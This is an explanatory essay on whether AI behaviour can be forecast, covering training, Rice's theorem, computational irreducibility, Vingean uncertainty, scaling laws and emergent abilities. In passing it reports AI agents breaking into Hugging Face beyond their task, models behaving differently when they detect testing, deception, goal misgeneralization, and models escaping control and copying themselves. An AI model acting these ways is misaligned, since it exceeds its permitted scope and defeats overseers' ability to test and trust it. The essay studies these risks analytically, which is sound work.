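# Can AI behaviour be predicted in advance, and can anyone prepare without forecasts?

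## What would have to be predicted, and the claim that nothing can be prepared without it

Predicting the behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) means stating in advance what AI systems will be able to do and how they will act. Companies that build large AI systems make such predictions when they decide how much computing power to buy for the next one. Governments make them when they write rules for systems that do not exist yet, and a hospital makes them on a smaller scale when it lets a chatbot summarise patient notes. The field draws on statistics, computer science and the older study of forecasting. Prediction has become a matter of public policy because safeguards against some abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone design a biological weapon, need to be in place before AI systems acquire those abilities.

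Some campaigners and researchers argue that nobody can foresee what the next AI system will do or see inside the present ones. If they are right, whether anyone can still prepare depends on how these systems are created, what exactly one would be predicting, and what "predictable" means.

### How developers make a language model

Most of the systems at issue are language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a passage, it uses these parameters to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

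At the start of training, the model's parameters are random and its predictions are worthless. Developers feed it a passage from an enormous collection of text and compare its probabilities for the next token with the token that came next. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. In the usual version, called cross-entropy, the loss for one token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and complete certainty in the right answer gives zero. Gradient descent then works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and shifts the parameter a little that way. The cycle repeats across trillions of tokens. According to a textbook chapter published by Manning, training uses this loss instead of accuracy because gradient descent needs a measure that changes smoothly,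 and accuracy jumps from wrong to right.

Nobody specifies arithmetic, French or computer security in this procedure. If a model learns to do sums, it is because parameters that do sums help predict text with sums in it. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, points out that the readable code engineers write is the machinery for adjusting the numbers, not the AI itself. (The site is the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which argues that AI smarter than humans would kill everyone.) In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts AI with ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer added that function, whereas nobody programmed the way a model summarises a financial document.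 He compares the process to growing a plant, where the gardener's choice of species, water, light and trellis roughly determines where the plant grows but not its exact shape.

Developers then train the model further, for instance on human ratings of its answers, and many now let it use more computing power while it works on a question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, these two methods have supplied a growing share of recent improvement, whereas earlier gains came mostly from making models larger. The model uses the extra computing power to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. This text looks like reasoning and often improves the answer, but it may not faithfully reflect the computation that produces the answer.

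Developers find out what their systems can do by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers. A benchmark score tracks what people care about more closely than the loss does, but still imperfectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system turns out to be.

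### Arrival, conduct and reasoning

People who call AI unpredictable may mean that nobody can predict when an ability will arrive, what a given model will do once people use it, or how the model reaches its answers. Someone can know one of these without knowing the others. A parent may know roughly when a teenager will be able to drive, for example, without knowing how the teenager will drive alone or how the teenager's brain makes decisions at the wheel.

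A learner driver's parents can count her lessons, look up her test date and predict to within a few weeks when she will be able to drive alone. They cannot tell from this whether she will speed at night or how she judges a gap in traffic. A friend who has ridden with her for a year can say with some confidence that she will stop at every amber light, but he could not have predicted when she would pass the test, and he does not know what she is thinking when she brakes. Her instructor had her talk through each manoeuvre aloud, so he knows that she decides by considering the mirror, her speed and the gap. He may still have been wrong about when she would learn to parallel park, and he cannot say what she will do with three friends shouting in the back seat.

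Predicting when AI will gain an ability is a question of capability, meaning what a system can do when someone gives it a task and helps it succeed. Predicting conduct is a question of propensity, meaning what the system tends to do in ordinary use. For example, a model may be able to write malicious code but almost never do so. Reasoning includes both the written chain of thought and the underlying computation.

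Different worries call for different predictions. Someone who wants defences ready before models can help a novice make a pathogen needs to know when that capability will arrive. Someone who worries that a chatbot will flatter its users needs to know how it will behave, and a sample of its conversations may be enough. A model that behaves well only while someone is testing it is harder to predict, because its record is misleading and one would want some view of its reasoning. This case is plausible, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

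### Predictable by whom, how far ahead, and in what detail

Calling a thing unpredictable, full stop, leaves out most of what one needs to know. A paper by Zhou and colleagues, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), supplies a definition that fills in the gaps. It concerns what the paper calls validity, meaning any measurable result that matters, such as whether an answer is correct or a journey safe. Unpredictability is then the error that remains when the best available predictor has done its work:

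Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S(p̂, v) ]

F_b is a family of predictors with a limited budget b of data, computing power or time. Each predictor p̂ takes the history so far and gives probabilities for a result at time h ahead. The actual result is v, the scoring rule S penalises probabilities that were far from v, and E is the average over cases. Q is therefore the average penalty of the best predictor in F_b. A bigger budget or a better family of predictors can lower Q, which is why things that look unpredictable sometimes become predictable.

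However, extra effort can't reduce prediction error below a certain level. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the predictor has this exactly right. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and what happened, its average error is still 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

The paper's own illustration is also about driving. Six imaginary self-driving cars each succeed on 62.5% of their journeys, so a table of average performance would rank them equal. But one car fails on winding roads and another fails in fog, and in each case a simple formula with a single input predicts the failures well. For two more cars the formula needs both inputs. The last two fail in no pattern that such formulas can find. A passenger would do well to choose a car whose failures follow a pattern, because she can then stay at home on the bad days. The paper calls the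 conditions under which a system predictably works its validity envelope. (Predictability alone is no virtue, as the paper admits: a car that always crashes is perfectly predictable.)

The last two parts of the definition are time span and level of detail. A forecast may cover the next answer or the state of the technology years from now, and a single request or the average over a whole benchmark. A good record at one combination is little evidence of accuracy at another. Insurers, for example, can predict well for ten thousand drivers as a group and very poorly for any one of them.

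The definition matters for the argument about preparedness because it doesn't require understanding how the AI system works. The predictor only has to estimate whether the result will be acceptable, without reproducing what the system does. In one experiment that the paper reports, researchers trained a small separate program to guess where GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would fail at tidying up data. The program used features of each task and basic facts about the model, such as its size. Refusing every item to which it gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. These predictions from the outside were useful, but they concerned a common, harmless kind of failure in a model that already existed. They also relied on a stock of past cases that people had already marked right or wrong, which nobody has for a kind of harm that has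 never happened.

### The argument that nobody can prepare

Set out in steps, the bleak view runs as follows.

1. To prepare for something, one must know what is coming.
2. Nobody can foresee what AI systems will be able to do.
3. Nobody can read how an AI system reasons internally.
4. Therefore nobody can prepare.

As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. Foreseeing abilities and reading internal reasoning are two ways to learn what is coming, but people also learn by watching what a system does, as the teenager's friend did. The argument needs a further premise that no other source would be enough. Its first step is also ambiguous, because knowing what is coming could mean knowing the date and form of a harm, or only that some general sort of harm is possible. A town on a river can build a flood wall without knowing the year of the next flood, although it has records of past floods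 to go by.

The conclusion has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that preparation is impossible without predictions, and a single safeguard that worked against a harm nobody had forecast would refute it. The weak form is that preparation without predictions will come late, cost too much or guard against the wrong thing. This is a claim of degree and is much harder to refute. Assessing it requires asking how much lead time, the interval between a warning and the event, a forecast would have given, and how much the false alarms would have cost.

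Most of the published statements support only the weak form of the claim that we need to know what is coming. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful models, calls it essential to have a range of dates for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. PauseAI's *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think* says that if the estimates are too far off, "we may not be able to prepare in time", which is a concern about preparing too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem for governments, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, their measures may be useless or even harmful, but if they wait for firm evidence, society may be left vulnerable.

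PauseAI's *AI models are unpredictable digital brains* makes a bolder claim about abilities, that nobody can predict what models will be able to do as they get bigger. It gives the example that researchers discovered, some 18 months after GPT-4 had finished training, that the model could hack websites on its own. This shows that people can miss the abilities of a model that already exists, which is a slightly different problem from failing to forecast them.

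*AI governance challenges part 1*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), separates the problem of testing existing models from that of predicting future ones. A test can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. If a model lies in one of a hundred tests, it can lie, but if it lies in none, the testers know only about those hundred situations. (Even if the hundred were a fair sample of ordinary use, a clean record would be compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with lying in up to about 3% of cases.) The article compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who do not know how many eggs there are. It is more measured than PauseAI about future models. It says that larger models mostly improve gradually, but that sometimes an ability appears abruptly, such as answering questions in Farsi, and that such emergent abilities make it unsafe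 to infer the next model's skills from the last one's.

Amodei, writing in April 2025, supports the premise about internal reasoning and ties it to prediction. He argues that because researchers do not understand the mechanisms inside models, they cannot meaningfully predict harmful actions that the developers never intended, and so they struggle to rule them out. This conflicts only partly with the GPT-3 experiment, in which an outside program predicted failures quite well, because Amodei has deception in mind, and a deceptive system's outward behaviour is a poor guide. He compares testing for deception by conversation to asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. He also treats understanding as a matter of degree and writes that every advance helps. By then Anthropic had identified over 30 million "features", internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized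 model, and suspected that even a small model might hold a billion.

An essay in Scientific American comes closest to the strong form of the claim that nothing can be prepared without prediction, concluding that none of the current safety efforts will make human-level AI safe. It relies on the work of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who considers reliable prediction close to impossible even with today's systems. Yet Yampolskiy, in a statement that the campaign group ControlAI published, demands hard limits now on AI that improves itself, and a limit imposed before the harm is a form of preparation. PauseAI also says that the emergence of abilities is fundamentally hard to predict, and still calls for a pause because there is a small probability that the danger is months away. CFG recommends legal liability for developers, controls on hardware and internationally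 supervised research facilities, which it chose because they do not rely only on testing for abilities.

MIRI goes furthest in treating uncertainty about timing as a reason to act soon. When the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, but he was right to send the warning. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* argues that, because the date is similarly hard to predict for AI and there may never be a clearer warning, humanity should react soon. MIRI accordingly wants to delay superintelligence for as long as necessary. This argument still depends on a very confident forecast of the outcome, though not of the date, and a reader who doubts that outcome will not find the urgency compelling.

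Delay also appeals to people who accept the weak form, since it adds lead time directly. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts, proposed in July 2026 delaying superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the proposal, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that this would give society more time to prepare.

Others reject the premise that nothing can be prepared without prediction. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists steps people can take today, including spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says we should assume every model can escape its developers' control and copy itself, and build safety measures that work even if it can. Nobody would then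 have to forecast when models will gain that ability, but developers would have to pay for the same protection around models that turn out to be harmless.

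## What mathematics and logic say about predicting a capable system

Some people who call AI unpredictable mean that prediction is logically impossible, however much data or skill we have. They rely mostly on a 1950s theorem about computer programs, on the idea that the only way to learn the outcome of some processes is to run them, and on an argument that nobody can foresee the actions of something smarter than themselves. These arguments are about what a given system will do and don't apply to when a new ability will arrive.

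### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can always tell correctly whether another program has a given behaviour. The theorem covers any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as deleting a file at some point. It does not cover features of a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines, which anyone can check by looking.

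The proof builds on the halting problem, which Alan Turing settled in 1936. Suppose a program, H, could determine whether any program would ever finish on any input. Someone could then write a second program, D, that takes a program's text and uses H to predict whether that program would finish when given its own text. D loops forever if H predicts that the program would finish, and stops otherwise. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts D will do, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist.

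Rice's theorem follows because a checker of behaviour could do H's job. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program ever deletes a file. Take some program P and an input, and write a new program that first runs P on that input, sealed off so that P cannot touch any files, and afterwards deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly if P finishes. The checker's answer would therefore settle whether P finishes, and we have just seen that nothing can settle this for every P. The same trick works for other behaviours. (If a program that loops forever already counts as having the behaviour, as with "never deletes a file", one runs the argument on the opposite behaviour.)

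Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply this to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They show that, given a "judge" function that marks each output of an AI as acceptable or not, no program can tell for every possible AI whether the judge would accept all its outputs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that nobody can verify in general whether a human-level AI does what people intend. The paper assumes that such an AI is Turing-complete, meaning it could run any program if it had unlimited memory and time.

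However, the theorem only rules out a checker that works for every program. Many individual programs are easy to judge. For example, anyone who reads code can prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never delete a file. Software engineers also use checkers that reject some harmless programs in order never to pass a harmful one. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI out of parts already proved to behave well, instead of inspecting an arbitrary AI afterwards.

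The proof also depends on runs of unlimited length. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, and its developer can cap the number of tokens so that every answer ends. A tester can then find out how the model will answer a particular prompt by running it. Models usually pick among likely tokens at random, but the tester can fix the random choices beforehand and get the same answer every time. Melo and colleagues point out that if the input has a fixed length of L bits, one could in principle try all 2^L inputs and settle the matter.

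In practice, there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, different prompts of 20 tokens, which is about the length of a sentence. A tester who had run a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^35 of them by now. Most of the rest are gibberish, but some may make a normally well-behaved model misbehave, and attackers search for those.

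Some methods are cleverer than trying every input, but they have limits too. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports a recent proof that checking a feed-forward network's behaviour over all inputs is NP-hard. In such a network, data passes from input to output without loops. NP-hard means that, in the worst case, the time every known method takes grows extremely fast as the network gets larger. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) finds a problem that is harder still, using a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Deciding whether two of these simplified transformers always behave alike can take memory that grows exponentially with their size. For transformers closer to the real ones, the question becomes undecidable again, but that result assumes the numbers inside the network can have as many digits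 as they need, which no actual chip allows.

These results concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that particular systems may still be easy to check. Engineers have built working verification tools for feed-forward networks and enter them in a yearly competition. For transformers, verification is still largely impractical.

Agents are harder to predict by running them in advance. An agent is a model that repeatedly acts, takes in the result and acts again. Melo and colleagues note that this loop may never end, which brings back undecidability unless the designer forces a stop, for example with a step counter. Even with a step counter, an agent gets its inputs from web pages, other programs and people's replies, so to run its next month in advance, a tester would also need to know what those sources will send it during that month.

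### Processes that have no shortcut

Anyone can work out where the hands of a clock will be in a thousand hours without watching it for that long. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes have no such shortcut. He observes that one can always calculate what a physical system will do by simulating every step. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way, so finding its state after a million steps requires going through all of them.

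Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black or white cells. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. One of them, Rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, which is why physicists regard it as irreducible.

Irreducibility is less of an obstacle to prediction when people don't need to know every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail in each block, and looked for a rule that would correctly predict the blocks from then on. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata. Rule 146, for instance, produces a pattern that looks random. But if we group the cells in threes and count a block as black only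 when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which every black stretch loses one block at each end per step until it is gone.

Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, though, so it may not be. For rule 110, the simplest forecast Israeli and Goldenfeld found was that a particular five-cell pattern, if present at the start, never appears again, which they admit is trivial. Gases make a better case for coarse forecasts. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office in which each air molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the temperature of the room is still quite predictable.

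Wolfram writes in *Can AI Solve Science?* that an irreducible system always contains infinitely many "pockets" about which we can say something with limited effort, and that science is done in those pockets. So he doesn't think irreducibility makes everything unknowable, but the question someone cares about may lie outside the pockets. We can often tell that a chatbot will reply in French to a question in French, but that doesn't mean we can tell whether it will ever help a poisoner.

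Irreducibility also rules out only shortcuts. Someone with a copy of the process and a faster computer can still reach the millionth step before the original does. The philosophy paper *Setting the Demons Loose* argues more generally that irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability. For a language model, this means testers may have to run it to learn the exact words of an answer, as they already do in testing.

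### Predicting something smarter than oneself

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2019) claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to pursue its objectives, even if they know those objectives. He argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions. Because this argument is about intelligence, it would hold even for a program that always stopped.

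IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could always predict its next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge on the AI wiki Arbital, concludes that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up predicting its moves to build a program that played better than they did.

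The argument is good against an unaided person who claims to foresee everything, but it doesn't reach much further. A poor player can still foresee a grandmaster's move when there is only one legal move, or when the grandmaster is about to take back a queen. In a very simple game, being smarter gives no advantage at all: a bright ten-year-old plays noughts and crosses as well as anything ever will. And a person with a second copy of the chess program can learn all its moves by running the copy. This doesn't make the person any smarter, because the copy does the thinking, and so the contradiction disappears. (With a dangerous system, of course, running the copy may itself be dangerous.)

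Yampolskiy concedes that his result does not exclude statistical analysis that does better than chance. He also reviews what other people think one could predict about a superintelligence. For example, it would still have to obey the laws of physics and chemistry, so it could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe but that people can still make it safer, "because we are able to make some predictions about AIs we design".

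### Knowing the winner without knowing the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a more hopeful lesson from the same ignorance about moves. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an imagined game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same move for both in any position, yet he confidently predicts that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport may not know where he will turn, but she can be sure enough of arriving to get into the car. She only has to know that he wants to get her there, drives well and knows the city.

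Chess ratings put numbers on this. Under the usual formula, a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. An advantage of 400 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 91 points, and nobody has to foresee a single move to say so. At 800 points the figure is 0.99. As the gap widens, the weaker player finds the moves harder to guess and the result easier.

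*Vingean uncertainty* uses a chess example to show how much forecasting a player's moves can differ from forecasting the result. Suppose a novice playing Deep Blue gives each of its legal moves a percentage chance, say 30% for one that looks strong to him and 1% for one that looks like a blunder. Now replace Deep Blue with a machine that picks its moves at random using those percentages. His forecast of the next move stays the same, but his forecast of the result is completely different. A move he thought unlikely should make him expect to lose sooner if Deep Blue plays it, because it is probably stronger than he realised, but to win sooner if the random machine does.

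One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that this isn't mysterious, because a thermostat works the same way. We know it will keep the room at 20°C but not when it will turn on the heating, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. I think this makes the point more useful, because it shows that forecasting a result takes a goal and a track record but no theory of intelligence. The rating formula works because chess players have played many rated games and nearly always want to win, and it would fail badly for a player who had taken a bribe to lose.

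People can also forecast chess moves to some extent, as probabilities. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess* (Regan, 2024) describes a model that assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. The model uses strong chess programs to help judge the moves, which weakens it as a counterexample.

### What a planner can do with this

A planner dealing with a very capable system may therefore know that it will reach its goal without knowing how. That is enough to decide whether to give it the goal at all. It is also a reason for planners to guard whatever needs protecting rather than the routes they imagine an attacker taking.

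Another option is to limit what the system can act on. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine every move a strong chess program might make, but knows that it won't knock over the board, because it has no arms. An agent with internet access can act in many more ways. Großmann recalls this year's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems went beyond what its task intended, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Anyone who knew the task could have guessed that the agents would keep trying to complete it, but it was much harder to guess that they would break into another company to do so.

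The planner's bigger problem is that the goal may be uncertain too. Chess programmers write the goal into the program, whereas a language model acquires whatever goals it has in training. Großmann's list of known training failures includes "goal misgeneralization", in which a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. A confident forecast that the system will succeed is then no reassurance, because nobody knows what it will be trying to do. *Vingean uncertainty* suggests that we may still be surer of a smart agent's intermediate steps than of its final aim, since some steps, such as gathering energy, are useful for almost any aim. A planner could watch for those steps, though this is a guess about agents that do not exist yet.

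Rice's theorem and Yampolskiy's argument rule out a general method for predicting exactly and with certainty what any system will do. But few plans need one. A hospital that lets a chatbot summarise patient notes needs to know roughly how often it will leave out an allergy, but not how it will word each summary. Staff can estimate that rate from a sample of summaries. They can also predict that if the chatbot has no access to the prescription system, it will not change a prescription, whatever else it does. Such forecasts are statistical, partial or conditional, and no theorem rules them out. People can only find out whether they are accurate enough to rely on by making them and checking the results.

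## Predicting capabilities from scale

Training a large model is expensive, so developers try to forecast how good it will be before they start. They train much smaller models, measure how these improve with size, and extend the curve. This method predicts loss fairly well, but it predicts test scores on only some tasks. PauseAI, by contrast, claims that nobody can predict what models will be able to do as they get bigger. Anyone who wants early warning of a dangerous ability needs to know why the method works on some tasks and fails on others.

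### From computing power to loss, and from loss to a score

Predicting a model's test score directly from its size works badly. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* and missed by more than 30 percentage points on average. They did much better when they predicted the loss first and then used it to predict the score.

For the first step they use a standard formula, called a scaling law:

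L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants that researchers choose to fit the small models. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training text, because no predictor can always predict the next word correctly.

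Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. If a developer divides a fixed budget between size and text in the best way, the formula reduces to a power law in computing power alone, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show:

L(C) = E + K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)

If α and β are both 0.3, then γ is 0.15. Ten times the computing power then removes about 29% of the loss above E, and a hundred times as much removes half.

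The second step turns loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a + b is the highest score the curve allows, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness (it is negative, because accuracy rises as loss falls). On a test with four options per question, b is 0.25 and a is 0.75. If L₀ is 1 and k is −10, a model with a loss of 1.4 scores 26%, barely better than guessing. At 1.2 it scores 34%, at 1.0 it scores 63% and at 0.8 it scores 91%. Each step lowers the loss by 0.2, but the first adds 8 points to the score and the next two add 29 each.

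Bhagia and colleagues fitted both curves on 16 models with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, then predicted the scores of two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training all 16 small models took less than 1% of the computing power used for the two large ones. The largest model took about 200 times as much computing power as the small model that used the most. On four of the eight tests, including MMLU, a well-known collection of exam questions in many subjects, the forecasts were within 2 points of the real scores. The average error over all eight was about 4 points.

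### What has to stay the same

The first step assumes that the law keeps its shape beyond the models used to fit it, and that the small models are as good as models of their size can be. Lourie and colleagues describe a case where researchers got this wrong. A 2020 study found that developers should increase parameters much faster than text as budgets grow, but a 2022 study found that both should grow at the same rate. Developers who had followed the first study built models trained on too little text for their size. Later work traced the disagreement to choices of method that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and how carefully to tune.

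Tuning means choosing the settings of a training run, such as how far each step of gradient descent moves the parameters. To see how much tuning matters, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws on models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size, they could see no law. With 64 they found a law, but it extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

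Even a well-tuned law gets less reliable the further it is extrapolated. When the researchers fitted it several times on separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because nobody can estimate E well until the loss starts to level off. This uncertainty affected their comparison of two versions of the transformer that differ in where they rescale the numbers passing through the network. The version that does worse at small sizes eventually overtakes the other if each has its own E, but never does if they share the same E.

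The second step, predicting task scores from loss, assumes more than the first. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies two assumptions in the usual version: that a model's average loss is enough to predict its score on every task, and that the curve from loss to score is S-shaped. The first assumption can hold only for models trained on the same data. A model trained mostly on computer code and one trained mostly on novels may have the same average loss, but we wouldn't expect them to write equally good programs.

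Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often scores change predictably with loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell as models got larger, rose and then fell, jumped abruptly, showed no trend or were too noisy to read. Small changes in the set-up also affected the results. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one research group's results but rose smoothly in another's. One difference was that the first group offered fewer answer choices.

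Several differences between the two studies may explain how this finding fits with errors of only a few points. Bhagia and colleagues left out two tests because their results were noisy. They also measured loss on the correct answers to the test questions, which is closer to the score than loss on general text. They fitted an S-shaped curve, whereas the 39% includes only tasks where the score follows a straight line once the loss has been suitably transformed. So some of the other 61% can still be forecast, but it isn't safe to assume that a new task will be easy to forecast.

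Developers can sometimes tell beforehand which forecasts to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much a small model's loss on each test varied over the last ten saved versions from its training run. The more it varied, the worse the forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model tended to be, with a correlation of 0.82.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The argument about abrupt jumps began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their working test, in which models do no better than chance at a task until they reach a certain scale, and much better than chance after that. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models, and much of what campaigners say about unpredictable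 AI is based on this finding. They also wondered whether still larger models would gain abilities not yet seen.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors replied that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers. Many tests give no credit for a nearly right answer. If an answer is 10 tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^10.

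| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right, 10 tokens | Whole answer right, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

When each token is marked separately, the model improves steadily from 70% to 99%, but its score on whole ten-token answers jumps from about 3% to about 90%. With longer answers, the jump comes later and looks more abrupt, though nothing sudden has happened inside the model. The loss for one token is −ln(p), where p is the probability of getting that token right, so the score for the whole answer is e^(−10 × loss). A forecaster who can predict the loss on these answers can therefore predict the jump as well.

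A small test makes the effect look even stronger. If p is 0.5, the model gets about one answer in a thousand completely right, so a test of 100 questions will show a score of zero nine times out of ten, and the researcher would then record the ability as absent. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from arithmetic. A question that combines ten easy sums and requires every answer to be right is much harder than any one of the sums.

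The format of a question can also make an ability seem to appear late. Bhagia and colleagues scored their multiple-choice tests by checking which full answer the model assigned the highest probability. The more common method is to list the options in the prompt and have the model pick a letter, but models can't do this until they have several billion parameters. A researcher who used that method would have concluded that the small models lacked the knowledge being tested.

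Scoring does not explain every jump, though. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text from the same collection. Models with the same loss did equally well on their tests, whatever their size. But on certain tasks, performance improved sharply only once the loss fell below a particular value, under both smooth and all-or-nothing scoring rules. Du and colleagues therefore define emergent abilities by loss instead of size, and agree with Wei and colleagues that trends among weaker models don't reveal them. Lourie and colleagues (2025) also accept that a better metric removes some jumps but not others.

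If we knew the threshold for a task, we could use the first scaling law to estimate how much computing power it takes to reach it. But we usually learn the threshold only when a model crosses it, although researchers have tried to find thresholds earlier by fine-tuning small models.

In 2024 Schaeffer and other co-authors gave another reason why scores are hard to predict, which applies to multiple-choice tests. The score depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the three wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20%, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 40%, but it has also learned a common misconception and gives one wrong answer 45%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 0.92 instead of 1.20, but it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, one would have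 to predict how the probability the model gives each wrong answer will change with scale.

Accounting for something a forecast leaves out does not always improve it. Bhagia and colleagues tried a version of loss that takes the wrong answers into account. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this reduced the prediction error on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, from 11.4% to 6.2% of the true score, but increased the error on MMLU from 0.7% to 20.2%.

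### When every step has to succeed

The argument about scoring rules is only partly reassuring to someone planning for harm. If breaking into a computer network takes ten steps and all of them must work, then all-or-nothing scoring is the right way to measure the danger. As a model's reliability at each step rises smoothly from 70% to 90%, its chance of breaking in rises from 3% to 35%.

Measuring a model's success on each step of a break-in gives the planner more lead time than waiting for the first complete success. A model with a 70% chance of completing each step will almost always fail a test of complete break-ins, but a test of the separate steps shows that it already has most of the reliability it needs. The planner can track the per-step success rate from one model to the next and calculate when complete break-ins will start to work.

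The calculation is sensitive to small errors, however. If an estimate of 90% per step could be off by 2 points either way, the chance of completing all ten steps could be anywhere from 28% to 43%. The steps may also differ greatly in difficulty. If a model is excellent at nine of them but can't do the tenth at all, its average is high but its chance of completing the task is zero. When a later model learns the tenth step, there is a real jump in capability, and the danger appears suddenly.

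Retries make an even bigger difference. At 70% per step, a model that can try each step up to three times will complete all ten about 76% of the time, instead of 3%. An attacker can also start over. With a 3% chance per attempt, 25 attempts give about an even chance that at least one works. Whether retries are possible depends on the target, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders. But a planner who sees a 3% success rate on a test and concludes that the danger is distant may be badly wrong.

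### Better signals than loss

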